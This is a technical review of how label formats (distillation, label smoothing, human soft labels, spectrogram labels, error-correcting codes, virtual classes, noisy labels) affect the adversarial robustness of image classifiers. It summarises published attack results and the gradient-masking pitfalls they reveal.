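*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) confirmed that distillation had enlarged the logits, whose average ℓ₁ norm was 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner then repaired JSMA, mainly by dividing the logits by T before computing the gradient. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4 per cent of images against the distilled network, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded on 86 per cent and changed 45 pixels. They noted that the comparison isn't entirely fair because they had adapted the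 attack to distilled networks.

In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they introduced attacks that avoid the softmax altogether. Each one searches for a small perturbation that lifts the logit of a chosen wrong class above all the others. All of these attacks succeeded on every image, with and without distillation. The average perturbation towards a random wrong class was as follows:

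| Size of perturbation | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean length | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to a pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. On MNIST, the distances between original and adversarial images rose by 25 per cent at most, but on CIFAR-10 the Euclidean and per-pixel distances rose by about 80 per cent. The CIFAR-10 increase could reflect a larger margin, a harder search for adversarial examples or chance variation between the two networks. Even so, the per-pixel distance on the distilled CIFAR-10 network was only 0.023, or about 6/255, which is below the usual test budget of 8/255.

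Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the average Euclidean distance to a misclassified image. But the success rate of the original JSMA on the same task fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported.

An attacker can fool a distilled network without access to its gradients. Carlini and Wagner perturbed images on an ordinary network so that the wrong class's logit exceeded all others by a set margin. With a margin of 40, all of these images also fooled the distilled network. A margin of 20 was enough for a second ordinary network, so distillation made it somewhat harder for the images to transfer but did not prevent it.

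Dividing the logits by T should also have made FGSM work, but it did not, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Papernot and colleagues later extended defensive distillation to address its numerical instabilities.

### Early results with label smoothing

Label smoothing is a defence that takes less computation than distillation because it needs no second network. Shafahi and colleagues proposed it, along with a direct penalty on large logits, as an easy way to imitate the effect of adversarial training on the logits. Goibert and Dohmatob then tested their four kinds of smoothing on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They used a simple fully connected network, the small convolutional network LeNet and the larger ResNet18, and set α to 0.005, 0.1 or 0.4.

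Their attacks included the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps. For comparison they trained networks on images perturbed by three steps of PGD, with a budget of 0.25 on MNIST and 0.05 elsewhere. This adversarial training took between three and fifteen times as long as training with smoothed labels. The table gives the accuracy of LeNet under BIM, with the smoothing spread evenly over the wrong classes:

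| Data and budget | Hard labels | α = 0.005 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.4 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 11.4% | 81.7% | 70.0% | 39.8% | 94.0% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 0.0% | 81.5% | 68.9% | 16.5% | 49.8% |
| SVHN, 0.05 | 11.7% | 37.1% | 42.1% | 32.2% | 41.9% |
| SVHN, 0.2 | 0.0% | 36.2% | 34.5% | 19.3% | 1.4% |

Smoothing also preserved accuracy on unperturbed images, while adversarial training lowered it from 88.4 to 83.1 per cent on SVHN. Goibert and Dohmatob concluded that smoothing improves robustness in general and can compete with adversarial training, though it doesn't make a network perfectly robust.

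There are two reasons to doubt these results. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network lost almost half its accuracy when the perturbation budget doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, but the network with α = 0.005 lost only 0.2 points. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every image the same grey, and no classifier could do better than chance. Accuracy that hardly falls as the budget approaches 0.5 suggests that the attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist. It is also hard to see why training on labels that still assign 0.995 to the correct class should raise robust accuracy from 11.4 to 81.7 per cent, or why stronger smoothing should lower it.

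Researchers now routinely check that accuracy falls as the attack's budget grows. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), for example, raises AutoAttack's budget on CIFAR-10 from 4/255 to 32/255 and confirms that accuracy falls almost to zero.

Smoothing did much worse against Goibert and Dohmatob's other attacks. Under DeepFool, the CIFAR-10 ResNet scored 3.6 per cent with hard labels and 4.9 per cent with α = 0.1, and no smoothed LeNet scored above 4 per cent on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the CIFAR-10 ResNet reached 15.9 per cent with α = 0.4. But Goibert and Dohmatob concede in a footnote that they ran the attack for too few iterations on this network and the SVHN one, and that more iterations would have broken the models.

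Smoothing did better on MNIST, where second-best smoothing with α = 0.4 left LeNet with 47.4 per cent accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 2.6 per cent for hard labels. However, neither this attack nor DeepFool explicitly limits the size of the perturbation. With a large enough perturbation, an attacker can always turn an image into one of another class, so the remaining accuracy largely reflects how often the attack's search failed.

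### A smoothed network under stronger attacks

Fu and colleagues tested whether the robustness of smoothed networks was real. They used WideResNet-34-10, a large convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They first varied α and attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD. Smoothing gave marked protection only when α was above about 0.3, and the protection peaked at 0.9. At the usual value of 0.1, it gave no comparable protection, even against this standard attack.

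They therefore ran all their further tests at α = 0.9, an extreme value at which the label assigns only 0.19 to the correct class and 0.09 to each of the other nine. The network still classified 94.74 per cent of unperturbed test images correctly, because the correct class only needs the highest logit. A network trained on hard labels classified 95.44 per cent of them correctly, but its accuracy under PGD was zero.

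For comparison, Fu and colleagues used two adversarially trained networks, one trained with Mądry and colleagues' method and the other with a variant called TRADES. The first five attacks in the table are standard. The next three restart the search or adapt its step size, and the last uses images perturbed to fool an ordinary network.

| Attack | Smoothed, α = 0.9 | Adversarial training | TRADES |
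|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% | 84.92% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% | 64.87% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% | 56.12% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% | 55.09% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 73.15% | 51.14% | 55.89% |
| PGD on the logit gap, 20 steps | 74.10% | 50.73% | 53.69% |
| Restarts aimed at different classes | 25.02% | 50.34% | 52.55% |
| Automatic step size | 6.86% | 49.35% | 53.15% |
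| Restarts from diversified points | 0.15% | 49.13% | 52.71% |
| PGD images from an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% | 88.63% |

Under standard attacks, the smoothed network seems the most robust of the three. Under the strongest attack it gets almost every image wrong, while the adversarially trained networks lose only a few points compared with standard PGD. They also resist transferred images almost completely. (The TRADES network's 88.63 per cent is higher than its accuracy on unperturbed images, so the transfer test probably used a different set of images.)

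The attack with an automatic step size is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Fu and colleagues did not run the other three in this comparison, but adding them could not have raised the 6.86 per cent.

Even the results of the standard attacks showed warning signs. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) cites two rules of thumb from Athalye and colleagues: an attack with many steps should do more damage than one with a single step, and an attack with access to the network's gradients should do more damage than one without. Neither held for the smoothed network. Single-step FGSM lowered its accuracy more than 20 steps of PGD did, and adversarial images made on another network lowered it much more than FGSM did.

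The attack's starting point also had a large effect. The smoothed network kept 37.83 per cent accuracy within a Euclidean budget of 140/255 when Fu and colleagues started the Carlini-Wagner attack from the original image, but only 8.49 per cent when they started from a black image. For the adversarially trained networks, the difference was between one and two percentage points. Larger steps also made PGD-like attacks on the smoothed network more effective, probably because they move the search out of regions where the gradient doesn't help the attack.

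### Why the gradient misleads

According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), Athalye and colleagues identified three kinds of misleading gradients: shattered, random, and vanishing or exploding. Defensive distillation makes gradients vanish. Label smoothing keeps the gaps between logits small, so the softmax doesn't make gradients vanish. For example, a ten-class network that matches its smoothed labels at α = 0.9 gives the correct class a probability of 0.19. When an attack uses the ordinary hard-label loss, the prediction-minus-target factor in the gradient is then −0.81 for the correct class and 0.09 for each wrong class, so the gradient at the logits is far from zero.

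The direction of the gradient is a likelier problem. With these factors, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

−0.81 ∇z₁ + 0.09 Σⱼ ∇zⱼ = −0.09 Σⱼ ∇gⱼ

where the sums run over the nine wrong classes and gⱼ is the logit gap to class j. The attack therefore tries to shrink all nine gaps equally. In an ordinary network, most of the weight goes to the wrong class with the highest logit. For the cat photograph with logits 10, 2 and 0, the dog gap gets 88 per cent of it. An equal mixture of nine directions can point far away from the nearest boundary, because the directions may partly cancel.

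This can't be the whole explanation, because PGD on the logit gap follows only one wrong class at a time and the smoothed network still kept 74.10 per cent accuracy under it. The attack picks the wrong class with the highest logit, but smoothing pushes all the wrong logits towards the same value, so this choice is almost arbitrary. Trying different classes in turn reduced accuracy to 25.02 per cent, which fits this account. Starting from diversified points reduced it to 0.15 per cent, so the slopes near the original image probably mislead the search as well.

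Fu and colleagues instead used a one-dimensional sketch to suggest that smoothing moves the points where two logits cross farther apart, which leaves fewer boundary points within the budget. Their own results count against this as the main cause, since stronger attacks found a boundary point within the budget for nearly every image. They acknowledged that they did not know why smoothing changes the network in this way. They also thought that Jiang and colleagues' proposal, that one term in the attack's loss dominates the gradient, was too sweeping.

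Naseer and colleagues argue that smoothing flattens the loss only near the training data and leaves vulnerable regions slightly farther out. They regard this as a new kind of gradient masking that the usual checks can miss. To demonstrate this, they combined smoothing with a weak, single-step form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Stronger smoothing raised the network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from zero to about 75 per cent.

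Their theoretical argument is less convincing than their experiment. They claim that smoothed labels always give weaker gradients during training than hard labels, but smoothed labels give stronger gradients when the network is already confident, as in the cat photograph example.

### What the attacks reveal about the input margin

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, so the most informative figure for Fu and colleagues' smoothed network is the lowest, 0.15 per cent. Nearly every test image the network classifies correctly therefore lies within 8/255 of the decision boundary, and the 75 per cent accuracy under PGD is not evidence against this.

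Withstanding AutoAttack, today's standard test, is stronger evidence of robustness than withstanding PGD, but neither is proof. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) credits AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Yet *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with an added front end that resisted all of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, apparently through gradient masking. Gradient-free attacks could still break the individual networks, but not a random ensemble of several. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* likewise reports two defences for which gradient-free attacks were stronger than gradient-based ones. These studies concern defences other than softened labels. Recent work on softened labels, such as *Soften to Defend* (2024),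 uses AutoAttack to test them in combination with adversarial training.

Fu and colleagues' results leave open the possibility that smoothing changes margins. Suppose that a typical image has a margin of 1/255 in an ordinary network and 4/255 in a smoothed one. Both networks would still score close to zero at a budget of 8/255. To detect this difference, researchers would have to test a range of smaller budgets or measure the distance to the boundary directly, as Carlini and Wagner did for distillation.

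The few available figures for how far an attack must move an input are mixed. Distillation raised the Euclidean and per-pixel distances by about 80 per cent on CIFAR-10 but by no more than 25 per cent on MNIST. Shafahi and colleagues, using straight-line estimates, found no benefit on MNIST from smoothing with α = 0.75. Smoothing or distillation may therefore give a modest gain on some data sets, but it would be too small to protect against attacks with the usual perturbation budget.

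Fu and colleagues still recommend label smoothing where a low level of protection is enough, because it adds almost no overhead and defeats many common attacks. That protection depends on the attacker using a standard gradient attack on the smoothed network itself. An attacker can bypass it by training an ordinary network on similar data and perturbing images to fool that network. The smoothed network classified only 8.15 per cent of these transferred images correctly.

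## Labels that carry class similarity

Hard labels and uniformly smoothed labels both give every wrong class the same weight, so the label of a cat photograph doesn't show that cats look more like dogs than like trucks. Several groups have trained networks on more informative labels, hoping the networks would be harder to fool.

### Distances between targets

The hard labels for any two classes differ by 1 in two entries, so they are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Smoothing multiplies each label by 1 − α and adds a constant that cancels when one label is subtracted from another. This scales every distance by 1 − α, to 1.27 at α = 0.1 and 0.14 at α = 0.9, so the cat label is still as far from the dog label as from the truck label.

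Labels from annotators can break this symmetry. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and the labels are (0.8, 0.2, 0) for a cat photograph, (0.2, 0.8, 0) for a dog and (0, 0, 1) for a truck. The cat label is 0.85 from the dog label and 1.30 from the truck label.

These are distances between outputs, and moving the cat and dog targets closer together could even reduce the input margin. A network that fits the label (0.8, 0.2, 0) has a logit gap of only about 1.4 between cat and dog. If the slopes stayed the same, the dog boundary would move closer to the cat photograph, and an attacker who will accept any wrong answer only has to cross the nearest boundary. Similarity labels therefore help only if they also make the network's outputs change more slowly between cats and dogs.

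### Neural collapse

The symmetry of the labels reappears in the last layer of a trained network. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after the training error had reached zero and found a regular pattern in the features, which they called neural collapse. It has four parts:

1. The features of all training images in a class converge to the class mean.
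2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart. The cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(K − 1), which for ten classes means an angle of 96 degrees.
3. The last layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
4. The network predicts whichever class has the nearest mean.

With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle. With more classes they form its higher-dimensional counterpart, a simplex.

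Theorists explain the pattern with a simplified model in which the optimiser can place the features anywhere. If each class also has the same number of examples, nothing distinguishes one pair of classes from another. Mixon and colleagues proved that, with squared error, the best arrangement in this model is symmetrical. But the model has no input images, so it can't predict how far an image lies from the decision boundary. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also doubt that the model can deal with perturbations, in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*.

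Networks reach neural collapse only in the limit of long training, so those trained on hard labels for an ordinary length of time still retain some information about class similarity. A hard label gives every wrong class zero weight, so the loss is low whenever the wrong classes' logits are far enough below the correct class's logit, even if they differ from each other. For a photograph of an aeroplane, the network can therefore give bird a higher logit than car. To match a smoothed label, the network must give all the wrong classes equal logits.

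*When does label smoothing help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) examines how smoothing affects a network's features. It treats each class's weight vector as a template and each logit as a measure of how close the features are to that template. Smoothing draws the features towards the correct class's template and keeps them equally far from all the others. If every image in a class meets these conditions exactly, the images' features can differ only in directions that the last layer ignores, which is why the clusters become tight.

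Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Training Deep Neural Networks with Virtual Smoothing Classes*, used the same kind of plot for CIFAR-10 networks. With hard labels, the aeroplane and bird clusters lay closer to each other than to the car cluster. With α = 0.5, the three clusters formed a nearly equilateral triangle.

The lost similarity information matters when the network is used to train another network. On a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, a student network reached 64.1 per cent accuracy without a teacher, 65.3 per cent with a teacher trained on hard labels, and only 54.2 per cent with a teacher trained on smoothed labels.

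### Equal spacing, unequal margins

Classes with equally spaced features can have different input margins, because the earlier layers can amplify some changes to the image more than others. Suppose the class means are 10 apart, so the features of a typical cat photograph are 5 from the boundary with dog and 5 from the boundary with truck. If a change of 0.01 per pixel can move the features by 5 towards dog but only by 1 towards truck, the estimated margins are 0.01 and 0.05. An attack with a budget of 8/255 ≈ 0.03 can then change the prediction from cat to dog but not to truck.

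Papyan and colleagues reported that adversarial robustness tends to improve as the features collapse. To test how much protection collapsed features give, Su and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, long enough for the features to collapse, and attacked the training images with ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. Random noise of similar size hardly disturbed the collapsed structure, but PGD destroyed it and made the networks misclassify every image.

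The perturbed features moved almost exactly to the direction of a wrong class's mean, although their lengths varied. Su and colleagues then targeted a specific wrong class, moving each class towards the next one in the list, and every attempt succeeded. The class means were as far apart as ten equally spaced directions can be, yet a perturbation of 8/255 per pixel was enough to move an image's features from one class's direction to another's. Collapse may still accompany some increase in very small margins, which would reconcile this result with the report by Papyan and colleagues.

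Networks can also be robust without neural collapse. After ordinary adversarial training, the features of both original and perturbed training images formed the same simplex. But after training with TRADES, the features varied about ten times as much within each class and did not form a simplex.

The early layers of the ordinary networks seemed more robust than the last layer. A rule that assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean early-layer features classified about 40 per cent of the perturbed images correctly. However, those perturbations came from PGD attacks on the full network, and an attack on the early-layer rule might reduce its accuracy much further.

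### Labels from human judgements

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, built CIFAR10H, a data set of soft labels that record which classes people confuse. They collected 511,400 human judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image, and used the share of votes for each class as the image's soft label.

To test robustness, they took eight kinds of network already trained on the standard CIFAR-10 training set and trained them further on the test images, with either hard or human labels. In each of ten rounds, they held out a different tenth of the images for testing. They then attacked the networks by changing each pixel value by at most 4, presumably 4/255.

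Under FGSM, human labels halved the average cross-entropy compared with hard labels, from 5.65 to 2.83. Average accuracy rose much less, from 20.8 to 24.5 per cent. Accuracy improved in five networks, by as much as 12 percentage points, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in two. Under PGD, accuracy dropped to 0 per cent with hard labels and 1 per cent with human labels.

A network's loss under attack can fall without its input margin growing. For example, halving all the logits makes a network less confident in its mistakes but does not move the decision boundary. The networks trained on human labels were far less confident in their mistakes on unperturbed images, so lower confidence could explain most of the fall in their loss under attack.

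The gain in accuracy under FGSM is also weak evidence, because PGD found adversarial perturbations within the same size limit for nearly all the images that were classified correctly under FGSM. Human labels may still have enlarged margins that remained smaller than this limit.

Peterson and colleagues attribute the gain to the information about class similarity in the labels. They also found that the loss rose more slowly over successive PGD steps, and concluded that the networks take much more effort to attack. But an attack succeeds if it causes a wrong prediction, whatever the loss, and PGD almost always did so.

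The experiment also does not separate the effect of similarity from that of softness. Peterson and colleagues compared human labels with other soft labels, including one average label per class, but only on unperturbed images. They reported attacks only for networks trained further on hard or human labels, so smoothed labels with the same average softness might have lowered the loss just as much. The human labels may also contain too little information about similarity to move the boundary far, since about 30 per cent of the images accounted for most of the disagreement among annotators.

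### Spectrograms and random matrices

*Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaced the probability vector with a spectrogram, a picture of how a sound's frequencies change over time. The researchers made each label from a recording of a speech program pronouncing the class name. For CIFAR images, each label had 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The network learned to produce the spectrogram for an image's class, and its prediction was the class whose spectrogram was closest to its output.

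A ResNet-110 trained with spectrogram labels classified 92.7 per cent of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.2 per cent for one trained with ordinary labels. Chen and colleagues tested the networks against FGSM and a five-step version of it, both with and without a chosen wrong class. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on rescaled images, or about 15/255 on the ordinary pixel scale. Under attack, the networks trained with spectrogram labels were consistently more accurate than the ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, across three architectures.

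Class similarity can't explain this result. Spectrograms reflect how words sound, not what the objects look like, and random matrices worked about as well. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the labels' high entropy, roughly how varied the numbers within each label are, which they think gives a stronger training signal. Matrices with a single repeated number, which have zero entropy, did worst among the large labels. Labels didn't need to be large to improve robustness, since short random vectors also did well.

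The new format does not by itself require a different decision boundary. Suppose the label matrices Sₖ are equally long and equally far apart, as large random matrices nearly are. Take any ordinary network with probabilities pₖ and add a layer that outputs

Σₖ pₖ Sₖ

The squared distance from this output to Sₖ equals a constant minus a positive multiple of pₖ, so the nearest matrix always belongs to the most probable class. The new classifier therefore makes the same predictions as the old one and has the same input margins. Training with matrix labels might find a better boundary, but the matrix form alone doesn't guarantee it.

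The attack without a chosen class was also poorly suited to these outputs. It tried to move the output away from the correct spectrogram, which does not necessarily move it closer to another class's spectrogram. With ten classes and Euclidean distance, only nine of the 4,096 dimensions affect which label is nearest. If the output almost matches the correct spectrogram, the attack's first direction also depends on the small remaining errors.

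Targeted attacks avoid most of this problem because they pull the output towards a particular wrong label. The spectrogram networks did better against these attacks too. But an attack that takes only five steps from a single starting point is weak. A stronger attack would directly compare the output's distance to the correct label with its distance to a wrong one, try every wrong label, and take many more steps.

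Chen and colleagues argue that the gain doesn't come from the change of loss function, because label smoothing with cross-entropy also improves robustness. That argument relies on the early results of Goibert and Dohmatob. Fu and colleagues later cast doubt on those results by using stronger attacks. The same doubt applies to the spectrogram results.

### Error-correcting output codes

Engineers use error-correcting codes to recover a message when some of its bits arrive wrong. In 2019, Verma and Swami applied such codes to labels. Each class gets a codeword of N entries, each either 1 or −1, and the network predicts the entries separately. It then chooses the class whose codeword best matches its outputs.

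Their codewords for CIFAR-10 had 16 entries, and any two differed in eight. Cat is therefore as far from dog as from truck, so the codewords contain no more information about similarity than hard labels do, but they are meant to add redundancy. With hard labels, an attacker can change the prediction by raising or lowering a single logit, whereas flipping four of the eight differing entries in these codewords only produces a tie if the network's outputs are all 1 or −1.

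*Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (Zhang, Tondi and colleagues, 2020) reports Verma and Swami's finding that the codes reduced the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 29 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the attack was poorly suited to the codes. It works directly on the logits of an ordinary network, but with the codes it worked on the match between outputs and codewords, after the tanh function had squeezed every output into the range from −1 to 1. Changing a large output barely changes its squeezed value, so the attack receives a weaker signal.

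Their own attack works on the outputs before tanh. It repeatedly pushes the output that fits the wrong class's codeword least well, until all of them fit. They tested it on 300 images from each of three data sets, with a random wrong class as the target, and used longer codewords of 32 entries for a set of traffic signs with 32 classes. The table gives results for the strongest settings. The last two columns convert the published noise ratios into a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value, using the new attack for the codes:

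| Data | Success on codes, adapted Carlini-Wagner | Success on codes, new attack | Success on hard labels, Carlini-Wagner | Typical change, codes | Typical change, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 98.6% | 100% | 3.1/255 | 2.6/255 |
| Traffic signs | 42.3% | 93.3% | 81.5% | 2.9/255 | 1.9/255 |
| MNIST | 57.6% | 72.3% | 78.0% | 19.5/255 | 13.9/255 |

Most of the apparent protection on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs therefore came from the choice of attack. With enough steps, the adapted Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 92.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the codes improve security only slightly.

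The codes may have enlarged the margins somewhat, since the perturbations were about 20 per cent longer on CIFAR-10 and 40 to 50 per cent longer on the other two sets. Simple geometry would suggest a modest increase. If four outputs respond to perpendicular changes in the image, and each takes a change of length 1 to flip, a single change of length √4 = 2 flips them all. If they respond to similar changes, a shorter change is enough. But the comparison involves different attacks, and the coded classifier combined separate network branches, one for every entry, so the codes may not account for the whole increase.

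Verma and Swami had also hoped that low confidence would reveal adversarial images, but it did so only for the weakest perturbations. When Zhang and colleagues required attacks on CIFAR-10 to favor the wrong class by a larger margin, the network gave that class an average probability of 0.993, higher than the 0.908 it gave the correct class on unperturbed images.

Researchers still propose new codes as defences, for example in *Contrastive ECOC* (2025). The earlier *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) reports up to 17.4 percentage points more accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than Verma and Swami's design. Those tests used well-known attacks, which can make coded outputs look more robust than they are. On traffic signs, the purpose-built attack succeeded much more often than such attacks did.

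### Virtual classes

Zhou and colleagues wanted to reduce overconfidence without erasing class similarity. Their virtual smoothing labels add V extra classes that no image belongs to. The correct class gets a weight of 1 − α, the other real classes get zero, and the virtual classes share α equally. With three real and three virtual classes and α = 0.3, a cat photograph's label is (0.7, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The network classifies new images using only the logits of the real classes.

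The virtual weights are the same for every image, so they cancel in the difference between two labels, and the labels of any two classes are (1 − α)√2 apart, as with ordinary smoothing. The labels therefore contain no information about class similarity. But like hard labels, they let the wrong logits differ, so the network can retain similarities it finds in the images. In the plots of CIFAR-10 features, aeroplanes and birds again lay close together. A teacher trained on these labels also raised the student's accuracy in the 200-class experiment to 66.4 per cent.

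For robustness, Zhou and colleagues tested the labels only in combination with adversarial training. They used WideResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Standard AutoAttack aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn, which is all of them in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. With ten virtual classes there are 19 wrong outputs, so Zhou and colleagues also ran a version that aims at all 19:

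| Training method | Hard labels | Virtual smoothing, standard AutoAttack | Virtual smoothing, all 19 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.88% | 54.72% | 53.16% |
| TRADES | 54.01% | 57.11% | 54.80% |
| AWP, which also perturbs the weights | 56.20% | 60.68% | 57.34% |
| RST, which adds unlabelled images | 59.57% | 62.24% | 59.94% |

With the extra targets, the gain over hard labels shrank by more than half in every row, and for RST it fell from 2.67 to 0.37 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues say that the competition between the correct class and the virtual classes defends against targeted attacks, which then need more computation to succeed. They say that this is not the usual gradient masking.

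A simpler explanation is the output format. In the first row α is 0.9, so the label gives the correct class 0.1, each virtual class 0.09 and every other real class zero. A network that fits these labels ranks the virtual classes just below the correct one. AutoAttack targets the highest-ranked wrong outputs, so it can use all nine attempts on virtual classes, which can never become the prediction. An attacker could avoid this by first discarding the virtual logits, which doesn't change any prediction.

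The remaining gains could reflect slightly larger margins, but they are small. In ordinary adversarial training, uniform smoothing reached 52.79 per cent, 0.37 points below virtual smoothing, a difference of 37 of the 10,000 test images. For the other three methods, Zhou and colleagues also increased the weight on the part of the loss that promotes robustness, doubling it for TRADES and AWP, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement.

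## Wrong labels, and labels for perturbed training inputs

Suppose someone labels a photograph of a cat as a dog. A network that fits this hard label must predict dog for that photograph, although almost every similar photograph shows a cat, so it has to put a decision boundary between the photograph and its neighbours. The region where the network wrongly predicts dog can be so small that no test image falls in it, and then the mistake does not lower test accuracy. But an attacker can move a cat photograph into that region if the distance is within the allowed perturbation size.

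### One wrong label in a hundred

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, worked out how far this damage can spread. "Benign overfitting" refers to the observation that networks can fit wrong labels and still classify new inputs well. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

1. A set of n balls of radius ρ contains a share c₁ of the data. Each ball holds at least c₂/n of the data, all from a single class.
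2. Each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others.
3. The trained classifier predicts the given label for every training input.

If there are at least

(n / ηc₂) · ln(n/δ)

training inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ, an attacker with a budget of 2ρ can cause a wrong prediction on a share c₁ or more of new inputs.

In the proof, a random training input lands in a given ball and has a wrong label with probability at least ηc₂/n. The chance that this happens to none of m inputs is at most exp(−mηc₂/n), which is at most δ/n at the required sample size. By a union bound over the n balls, the chance that at least one of them has no mislabelled training input is at most δ. Otherwise, every new input in a ball is within 2ρ, the ball's diameter, of a mislabelled training input from its own class, and the classifier predicts the wrong class at that training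 input.

For example, if the inputs form 100 equally common clusters, each small enough to fit in one ball, and 1 per cent of the training labels are wrong, then with about 76,000 training inputs there is a 95 per cent chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled one. With 50,000, each cluster contains five mislabelled inputs on average, and fewer than 1 per cent of clusters contain none. Mislabelling 1 per cent of the training inputs can therefore leave 99 per cent of inputs vulnerable while test accuracy stays at 100 per cent.

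Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial problem. They took one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1 from MNIST, made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to them, and flipped some of the labels. When the added noise was weak, the images in each class were almost identical, so the network couldn't fit the wrong labels and remained robust. With stronger noise, the images differed enough for the network to fit the wrong labels. At some flip rates, its test error then stayed near zero while its error under a 400-step PGD attack rose steeply.

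The attack also seemed to exploit the wrong labels. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's features, most adversarial images lay close to mislabelled training images. Far fewer attacks succeeded after 20 training steps, when the network had fitted only the correct labels, than after 160, when it had also fitted the wrong ones. On the full MNIST data set, as the share of random labels grew, error under attack again rose much faster than ordinary test error.

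Sanyal and colleagues found that even correct hard labels can differ in how vulnerable they leave a classifier. CIFAR-100 gives each image a fine label, such as a species, and a coarse label for a wider group. They trained one network on the coarse labels and another on the fine ones, then added up the second network's logits within each group to get coarse predictions. The network trained on fine labels made fewer errors under attack at every perturbation budget. This fits the earlier calculation, in which merging several clusters into one class reduced the margin.

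### How much data the argument needs

Real images may not form dense balls with one class in each. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed both assumptions. Their theorem applies to any data in a bounded region of input space. Let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover the region. With at least

(8N/η) · ln(2N/δ)

training inputs, any two-class classifier that fits all the noisy labels is vulnerable on at least a quarter of new inputs at a budget of ρ, again with probability 1 − δ. Some balls may contain too little data to catch a wrong label. The proof shows that enough of the data lies in balls that are dense in one class, and that each of these catches at least one.

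N is too large for the theorem to explain the experiments. At a budget of 0.2 per pixel, covering all possible images of 784 pixels takes 5⁷⁸⁴ balls, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, and Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate the sample size at 10⁷⁸⁴. In the experiments, wrong labels already had a strong effect with 50,000 MNIST images.

The bound is nearly tight, so a better proof wouldn't remove the problem. Paleka and Sanyal consider data spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. For perturbations smaller than 1/4, some classifier fits 1.01ᵈ noisy labels and remains robust on almost all inputs. In 10,000 dimensions that is about 10⁴³ labels. The training inputs are so far apart that the classifier can fit the wrong labels in small regions around the mislabelled inputs, and almost no other inputs are close enough to be perturbed into those regions.

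Real data and real networks must therefore have some property that makes wrong labels more harmful. One candidate is dense regions in the data. If a share r of the inputs fits inside a single ball, a sample of order 1/η is enough to make r/4 of all inputs vulnerable. Another candidate is the shape of the pockets. Paleka and Sanyal imagine data on a line in a plane, where each pocket is shaped like a T. Its stem touches the line only at the mislabelled input, but its bar stretches out just above the line, so a small upward push makes the classifier misclassify many inputs. They conjecture, but have not proved, that simple networks have a bias of this kind, in which case a realistic amount of data would be enough to make them vulnerable.

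The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. Given twice the perturbation budget and somewhat more training data, random mistakes cause at least half as much vulnerability as mistakes chosen by an attacker. Human mistakes seem to do less harm. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which each label was the majority vote of three annotators. About 9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, yet under PGD the network was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. The same rate of random mistakes did more damage. On CIFAR-100, where about 40 per cent of the labels were wrong, human mistakes were again less harmful than random ones.

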